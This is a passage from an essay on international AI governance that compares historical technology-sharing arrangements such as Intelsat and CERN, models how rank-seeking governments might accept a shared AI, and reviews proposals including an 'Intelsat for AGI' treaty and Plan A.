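The leader also needed its partners, because a satellite system for telephone calls is worth little to its owner if other countries won't build ground stations or connect their networks to it. Partners brought customers and money, and American companies won most of the early contracts for the satellites. Sharing made the whole system more valuable, whereas splitting an existing stockpile of bombs evenly could not add to its total value.

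The United States was less generous outside Intelsat. From 1965 it limited the help it gave to countries that wanted to develop rival communications satellites. When France and West Germany needed an American rocket for their Symphonie satellites in the 1970s, the United States insisted that they not compete commercially with Intelsat. The Europeans took this as a reason to build their own launcher, Ariane. The American policy was partly meant to protect a single world system, but it also protected American industry's lead.

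The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat. It made few international calls, so a share based on traffic would have given it very little say. In 1971 it set up a separate system called Intersputnik. Intelsat is therefore an example of a leading state accepting its allies as partners but not accepting its main rival.

CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, was an even easier bargain because no member had a lead to give up. Twelve countries founded it in 1954 because none could easily afford the largest accelerators alone. They paid roughly in proportion to national income but had one vote each, and they agreed to publish the results and do no military work. Any wish to be first concerned Europe's standing relative to the United States, which sharing helped to improve.

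### Comparing the cases

Four features of these cases seem likely to have affected whether sharing was possible:

| | Could the good be divided? | Could partners check compliance? | How large was the lead? | Would the leader have stayed first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Plants and fuel could, but a monopoly couldn't | Only with very intrusive access | A complete monopoly, but a temporary one | Only during the transition |
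| Joint Moon landing, 1963 | The work could, but a solo first couldn't | Mostly, at the risk of exposing rocket secrets | Unclear, with each side ahead in something | No |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Yes, into ownership, votes and circuits | Yes, through accounts and traffic records | Very large among the partners | Yes |
| CERN, 1954 | Yes, into experiments and published results | Yes, because the work was open | None among the members | There was no leader |

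These four cases can't establish that leaders share a technology when they can stay first. Intelsat and the two failures fit that explanation, but the successful cases also had goods that were easier to divide, promises that were easier to check, and members who were allies or at least friendly neighbours. The friendliness alone could account for the whole pattern. Four features that can each be present or absent make sixteen possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. Testing whether keeping first place matters in itself would require cases that differ in that respect but are otherwise alike.

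The size of the lead doesn't have a simple effect either. The American lead was very large in both 1946 and 1964, but only the 1964 offer succeeded. A large lead makes the leader's concessions more valuable to others but also easier to doubt, because the leader can manage without the deal.

The cases still show that leading states are sometimes willing to share and don't always insist on keeping a majority. Kennedy proposed a tie within a year of his exchange with Webb, so a president who talks only about winning may still be willing to accept one. Statements such as "Whoever wins AI, wins" therefore don't show that an offer to share AI would be pointless.

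Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early atomic negotiations are effectively a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend learning more from how officials formed beliefs and made decisions than from the outcome itself. They also note that AI differs from nuclear technology in that private companies are developing most of it, its economic value is already large, and it is harder to monitor than nuclear material. Another difference they list is that a country with enough bombs to retaliate after any attack gains little from more, whereas the strategic value of better AI has no obvious ceiling. This difference would make a leading country more reluctant to stop at parity even if it wanted only security.

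AI also lacks some of what made Intelsat work. Comsat needed the cooperation of foreign telephone networks, whereas an AI developer can use its own model without its rival's help. But the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its most advanced chips, so the Intelsat precedent is more relevant to an AI shared among American allies than to one shared with China. Barnhart noted in 2022 that major advances in AI were often hard for non-experts to see or understand, which made them poorly suited to a race for prestige like the one to the Moon. That is less true now that more than a billion people use AI and it has solved famous mathematical problems.

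No leading state in these four cases completed an agreement that would have left it level with its main rival. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan came closest, but even under it the United States would have kept its advantage until the last stages. These cases can't show how a government behaves when it must give up its lead over a rival that it believes will keep its word.

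## What a shared AI could offer parties who care about rank

A government that would refuse an even split of a shared AI might still accept other terms. Partners can bargain over votes, vetoes, inspections, titles and fields of work as well as percentage shares, and a term that matters a great deal to one party may be easy for another to concede.

### Terms for different wants

A party that seeks only safety needs a guaranteed minimum share and some means of defending it. Those means matter more than the size of the share. Under majority voting, a country with 40% of the votes could lose every decision, whereas one with 10% of the votes and a veto over military uses could at least stop its partners from using the AI to attack it. The veto should cover only a short list of dangerous uses, because a party that could block everything could threaten to halt the project unless it got concessions.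 The party would also need inspections, since a veto over the shared AI wouldn't protect it from another AI that a partner was building in secret. *How to make the future better* similarly recommends protecting the sovereignty of countries that don't lead in AI, so that they feel less need to race.

Parties that want both resources and rank may accept parity if it counts as a shared first place. Under the alternat, an old diplomatic practice, each party to a treaty keeps a copy that lists its own name first. Two governments could similarly take turns chairing a shared AI and announce its discoveries together. Such gestures can change a decision if they raise the value of a tie. For example, suppose a government puts 40% of the weight on sole leadership and the rest on the square root of its share of resources. It stops preferring an even chance at everything to an equal split once a tie earns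 about a fifth of the credit for first place.

Titular leadership could work when one party wants recognition and the other wants control or money. The first might get the chair, the headquarters and its name on the project in return for accepting equal votes. Musk reportedly wanted to be OpenAI's chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge. A title could have satisfied that wish, though not his wish for a majority of the shares. But a title brings little prestige if everyone knows it carries no power, so it would probably have to come with some visible authority.

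The parties could also lead in different fields. Suppose each of two governments divides 100 points between leading in medicine and leading in space, according to how much it values each. If one puts 70 on medicine and the other puts 70 on space, each can lead in the field it prefers and score 70. A fair draw for both fields would give each only 50 on average. If both put 70 on medicine, giving each government one field scores 70 for one and 30 for the other, which in total is no better than the draw.

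Contests for status may divide in this way by themselves. Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests* reprints the abstract of a paper by Vlad Tarko, whose model predicts that markets tend to split the worst of these contests into competing hierarchies. Tarko adds that governments often support a single hierarchy instead. His prediction is harder to apply to AI, because whoever has the best general-purpose system will probably lead in medicine and space as well. The partners would have to maintain separate first places by agreement, for example by giving each government the final say over how the shared AI works in its field.

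A floor, a title or the lead in one field is worth nothing to a party that wants only dominance, so the others can offer it only a chance of full control. That would expose them to some risk of domination, and they would still need a way to get the loser to honour the result.

Negotiators won't know which kind of party they are facing, and they would learn more by offering a choice of packages than by asking. One package might include 45% of the resources, a veto and full inspection rights. Another might include 40% of the resources, the chair and weaker protections. A government that mainly wanted safety would take the first, and one that mainly wanted recognition would accept fewer resources and less safety to get the chair. If a government rejected both and held out for a draw, that would be a warning sign, but its partners would first have to rule out that it simply distrusted the guarantees.

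### A lottery with a floor

Suppose two parties toss a fair coin for the larger part of an AI, and the winner must leave the loser a secure 20%. The floor makes the lottery much more attractive to some parties and worthless to others:

| What the party values | Sure half | Draw for everything | Draw for 80%, with 20% for the loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only not falling below 20% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The square root of its share | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.671 |
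| The square root of its share (75%) and sole leadership (25%) | 0.530 | 0.5 | 0.628 |
| The square of its share | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Only being first, with a tie worth nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only having everything | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The party with mixed motives prefers an even split to a draw for everything, but prefers a draw with a floor to both. With the floor, it will gamble once sole leadership makes up about 7% of what it cares about, rather than 29%. A floor can therefore lead parties to gamble when they would otherwise have shared equally. That does little harm if the floor holds, because the loser keeps a fifth of a very valuable AI, but it could be disastrous if the winner later took that fifth away.

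A party that wants only to be first loses nothing by guaranteeing its partner a minimum share of the AI. If the partner wants only to be safe, they can split the AI 80/20 instead of flipping a coin for the larger share. No such bargain is possible with a party that wants everything, because any guaranteed share for its partner denies it total victory, and a lottery without that guarantee could leave the partner with nothing.

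Floors also need someone to enforce them. One option is to give every partner a kill switch that disables the AI. This suits parties that want safety, because they would not willingly destroy an AI that serves them. But a party that cares only about being first has nothing to lose by pressing the switch once it has come second.

### Three current proposals

Three proposals describe how governments might share or jointly limit advanced AI. William MacAskill wrote two of them for Forethought in January 2026, as part of a line of research he doesn't plan to continue. A non-profit group of forecasters published the third, Plan A, in July 2026.

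MacAskill's first proposal, published by Forethought, is a global convention to govern an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up technological progress as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. The United States would promise in advance to stop developing frontier AI for one month once an expert panel judged that this period had begun. During that month it would host talks on treaties covering AI, new weapons, space resources and other matters. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too, but MacAskill expects the United States would probably still be "calling the shots". He compares this to the founding of the United Nations, when countries earned membership by joining the Allies but the United States wrote nearly all of the charter.

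This convention would not change the ranking. If the American lead is longer than a month, as MacAskill expects, the United States can pause and still be first. He argues that it would gain from pausing because other countries would have less reason to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack it pre-emptively. The other countries would get a chance to be heard and perhaps some treaties.

MacAskill considers the objection that these treaties would have no force because the United States would soon have all the power. He replies that the United States might keep to them anyway, or that the treaties could require further AI development to happen through an international collaboration. The first possibility would not reassure a frightened rival. The second might, but it would in effect replace the convention with a shared AI.

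MacAskill's second proposal is for a shared AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the satellite organisation. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and eight other founding countries would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that followed the rules, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to shares, though companies that bought shares would get no votes. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

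Each founder would also have access to kill switches for the project's data centres and hold part of the encrypted model, which nobody could run unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The United States would thus get the title of leader and control of ordinary business, while its allies would get real protection against it. MacAskill acknowledges that the plan "allows the US to entrench its dominance in AI", and thinks Washington would not accept it otherwise.

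A shared AI would suit an American government that wanted to be first and could tolerate limits. Intelsat is a precedent for sharing with allies as a way to win. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States was behind in the space race in the early 1960s but ahead in communications satellites, and wanted a quick victory. Building the satellite system with other countries served that aim better than imposing it on them, because much of the purpose was to win them over.

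China would get much less. MacAskill assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, but he encourages it to join later. Even if China bought all of the 23% of shares for sale, the founders would hold 67%, just enough for a two-thirds majority without it. If China stayed outside and stopped training frontier models, it would receive access to some of the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. These terms would give China a minimum, but it would have to rely on the members' promise because it would have neither a veto nor a kill switch.

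The plan does make one symbolic concession, leaving Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. This concerns China's claim to Taiwan more than its standing in AI, but similar gestures about AI could be just as easy to make. The treaty would also be temporary, with permanent terms to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. A rival might join hoping for a better place later, but it would have to negotiate that place after AGI had arrived, when the United States might no longer need its agreement.

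Plan A would do much more to reduce the American lead. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it aims to delay superintelligence to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that it is an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI so that neither has to fear the other racing ahead. They would keep separate AI projects, so this is not quite a shared AI. Each would move its chips to data centres that the other could inspect, and both would raise the limit on their systems' capabilities at the same time and rate.

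Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, argues that China would have an extra reason to agree because it is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". The United States would give up much of its lead. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports that the US share of the world's AI computing power would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20% and everyone else's from 12% to 45%. The United States would still be first in computing power, but its systems and China's would be allowed to do the same things.

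The deal's main attraction for the United States is safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, compares it to nuclear arms control, in which the leading power also restrained itself to get an agreement. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons to the country that has it, because the country could lose control of it or a president could use it to end democracy. An American government that accepted this could give up its lead in return for more security, but one that wanted the lead for its own sake would get nothing in exchange. Plan A's creators estimate a 5–20% chance that something like it happens.

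One part of the plan does protect the leader's place, because the United States could sign without permanently losing its lead in chips. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, both sets would be destroyed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains that each country would then fall back on a store of chips roughly in proportion to the balance of power before the deal.

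For parties that care about rank, however, this threat has the opposite of its intended effect. The American advantage over China in computing power would be less than two to one under the deal and ten to one after its collapse. An American government that cared only about this ratio would be better off if the deal failed, and a Chinese government that cared only about it would hesitate to punish American cheating by destroying the data centres. China would keep the research that both sides had published, so the old American lead would not return in full, but the loss of resources would still deter only parties that want resources. Forethought raises the related concern that the two governments would be reluctant to destroy most of their own economies, and that China would start any new race in a much stronger position than it has now.

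### Does abundance soften rivalry?

Alexander argues that powerful AI would create "a massive surplus that can satisfy everyone". Eric Drexler develops this idea in AI Prospects' *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Almost everyone would strongly prefer a "Paretotopian" outcome to the present, and almost no one would be worse off.

Drexler imagines two actors who each start with half of the total resources and who value each doubling of their own resources equally. If the total grows by half, an even split gives each actor 1.5 times what it had, and an actor that seized 90% would have 2.7 times. If the total grows a thousandfold, an even split gives each 1,000 times what it had, and seizing 90% would give 1,800 times. Going from half to 90% is worth the same in both cases, but in the second it is small compared with what the actor would gain from an even split.

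The more the total grows, the less risk an actor should accept to seize a larger share. Suppose a failed attempt to seize 90% would leave an actor with only what it has today. If the total grows by half, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 41%. If the total grows a thousandfold, the chance has to be above 92%. Drexler thinks real people would be even more cautious, because most would care more about doubling their present income than about doubling an enormous windfall.

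A party that cares only about being first, and considers a tie no better than a loss, would try to get there first however small its chance of success. Drexler accepts that concern for status limits his argument. He thinks great wealth would help to some degree, since large differences in wealth could continue while everyone lived well, but he adds that "the value placed on power over others remains problematic". Great wealth helps when one party wants to be richer and the other wants only to be comfortable, but not when both want to be on top.

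Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that in a very rich world it is especially important for powerful actors to have "epsilon-magnanimity", a willingness to spend at least a tiny fraction of their resources on what others value. If a state could give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1% of its income, it might matter little whether it spent 0.1% or 10%, but it would matter enormously that it spent something. Guaranteeing the losers a decent standard of living might therefore be cheap even for a winner who cares little about them.

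They limit this principle to values that resources can satisfy and that nobody directly opposes. A wish to be first meets neither condition, because only one party can be first however plentiful resources are, and rivals want that position too.

Tarko expects contests for position to become more prominent as societies grow richer. He and Drexler can both be right, because their claims apply at different times. Before AI has made anyone rich, the coming surplus is a strong reason to sign an agreement. Ten years later, the parties may take their wealth for granted and care mostly about who is ahead. Drexler says his argument holds only if leaders face what is in effect a single decision about the whole expansion, rather than a series of small ones. Partners would therefore do well to settle rank at the start and to make each party's continued wealth depend on keeping the agreement.

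They could also avoid making the ranking permanent. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* criticises the ending of Plan A, in which people's present wealth could turn into lasting ownership of galaxies. Some of this criticism isn't about rank. If resources buy years of life, someone with one galaxy might live a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand, and could object to that without envy. But the essay also argues that people who expect a permanent ranking will take reckless risks to get a good place in it before AGI arrives, and will fight safety measures that might delay them.

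One of the essay's remedies is to leave most of space unclaimed and award it through later competitions. Partners in a shared AI could similarly award its leadership for ten years at a time. Losing one round would then be easier to accept, as long as the winner couldn't use its term to cancel the next.

### Should the wish to be above others count?

To get a government's agreement, negotiators may have to satisfy its wish to be first. Whether an AI built to serve many people should give weight to that wish is a separate question, a general version of which moral philosophers have debated for decades.

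Suppose two rival countries share an AI that could develop a medicine worth 10 units to one of them. The medicine would not harm the other country, but its rival's success would bother its government as much as losing 12 units. An AI that added up everyone's preferences would withhold the medicine.

The economist John Harsanyi, who defended a form of utilitarianism based on people's preferences, wanted to prevent results like this. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), he excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. In his view, people with hostile wishes remain members of the moral community, but those wishes have no claim to be counted.

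In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin instead drew the line between personal preferences, about what one has and does, and external preferences, about what other people get. He thought counting external preferences gives some people more than their fair weight. For example, if people who never swim support a new pool because they admire swimmers, each swimmer's wishes in effect count more than once. If racists want doctors to give scarce medicine to white patients first, black patients' needs count for less because others despise them. On Dworkin's view, the AI in the example should ignore the 12 units because they concern what the other country gets.

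His rule also excludes generous preferences, including the concern for strangers that epsilon-magnanimity partly depends on. Harsanyi's rule excludes only hostile preferences, which makes it more attractive for a shared AI.

But neither rule gives a clear answer about the wish to be first. An ambitious government may bear its rival no ill will and be glad to see it prosper in second place, while an envious one would accept a loss to impose a larger one on its rival. Yet both want to be first, which means the rival can't be. Dworkin recognised that personal and external preferences are often too closely tied to separate.

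A threatened country's fear can look just like envy, which makes the line even harder to draw. If a shared AI treated that fear as envy and ignored it, it would fail to protect the parties that most needed protection. Designers might have to give some weight to every objection to a rival's gains until they had safeguards good enough to make the fear unreasonable.

Excluding malicious wishes may also keep some parties from joining. A government that builds a powerful AI alone can have it serve all of its wishes, including the malicious ones, so it gives something up by joining a project that ignores them. But if the project counted those wishes, governments would have a reason to exaggerate them. If 12 units of displeasure were enough to block a rival's medicine, any government could claim 20. The others would then have to offer it something to stop objecting, which would reward spite, whether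 real or invented.

The founders of a shared AI could reduce the conflict by separating the terms of entry from the AI's later decisions. They might offer the chair, or 52% of the votes, to persuade a government that cares about rank to join. The AI could then ignore how much each member minded the others' successes when it chose which medicines to develop. The government would know this before it signed, and would have received the chair or the votes in return.

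Rules about what the AI may do are also easier to apply than rules about its members' motives. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, limits on the AI's values would prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. The AI would refuse to give any government sole command, so nobody would have to decide whether a government wanted it out of envy, ambition or fear. A government that would accept only sole command would stay out, but its partners could not have admitted it on those terms without giving up their own protection.
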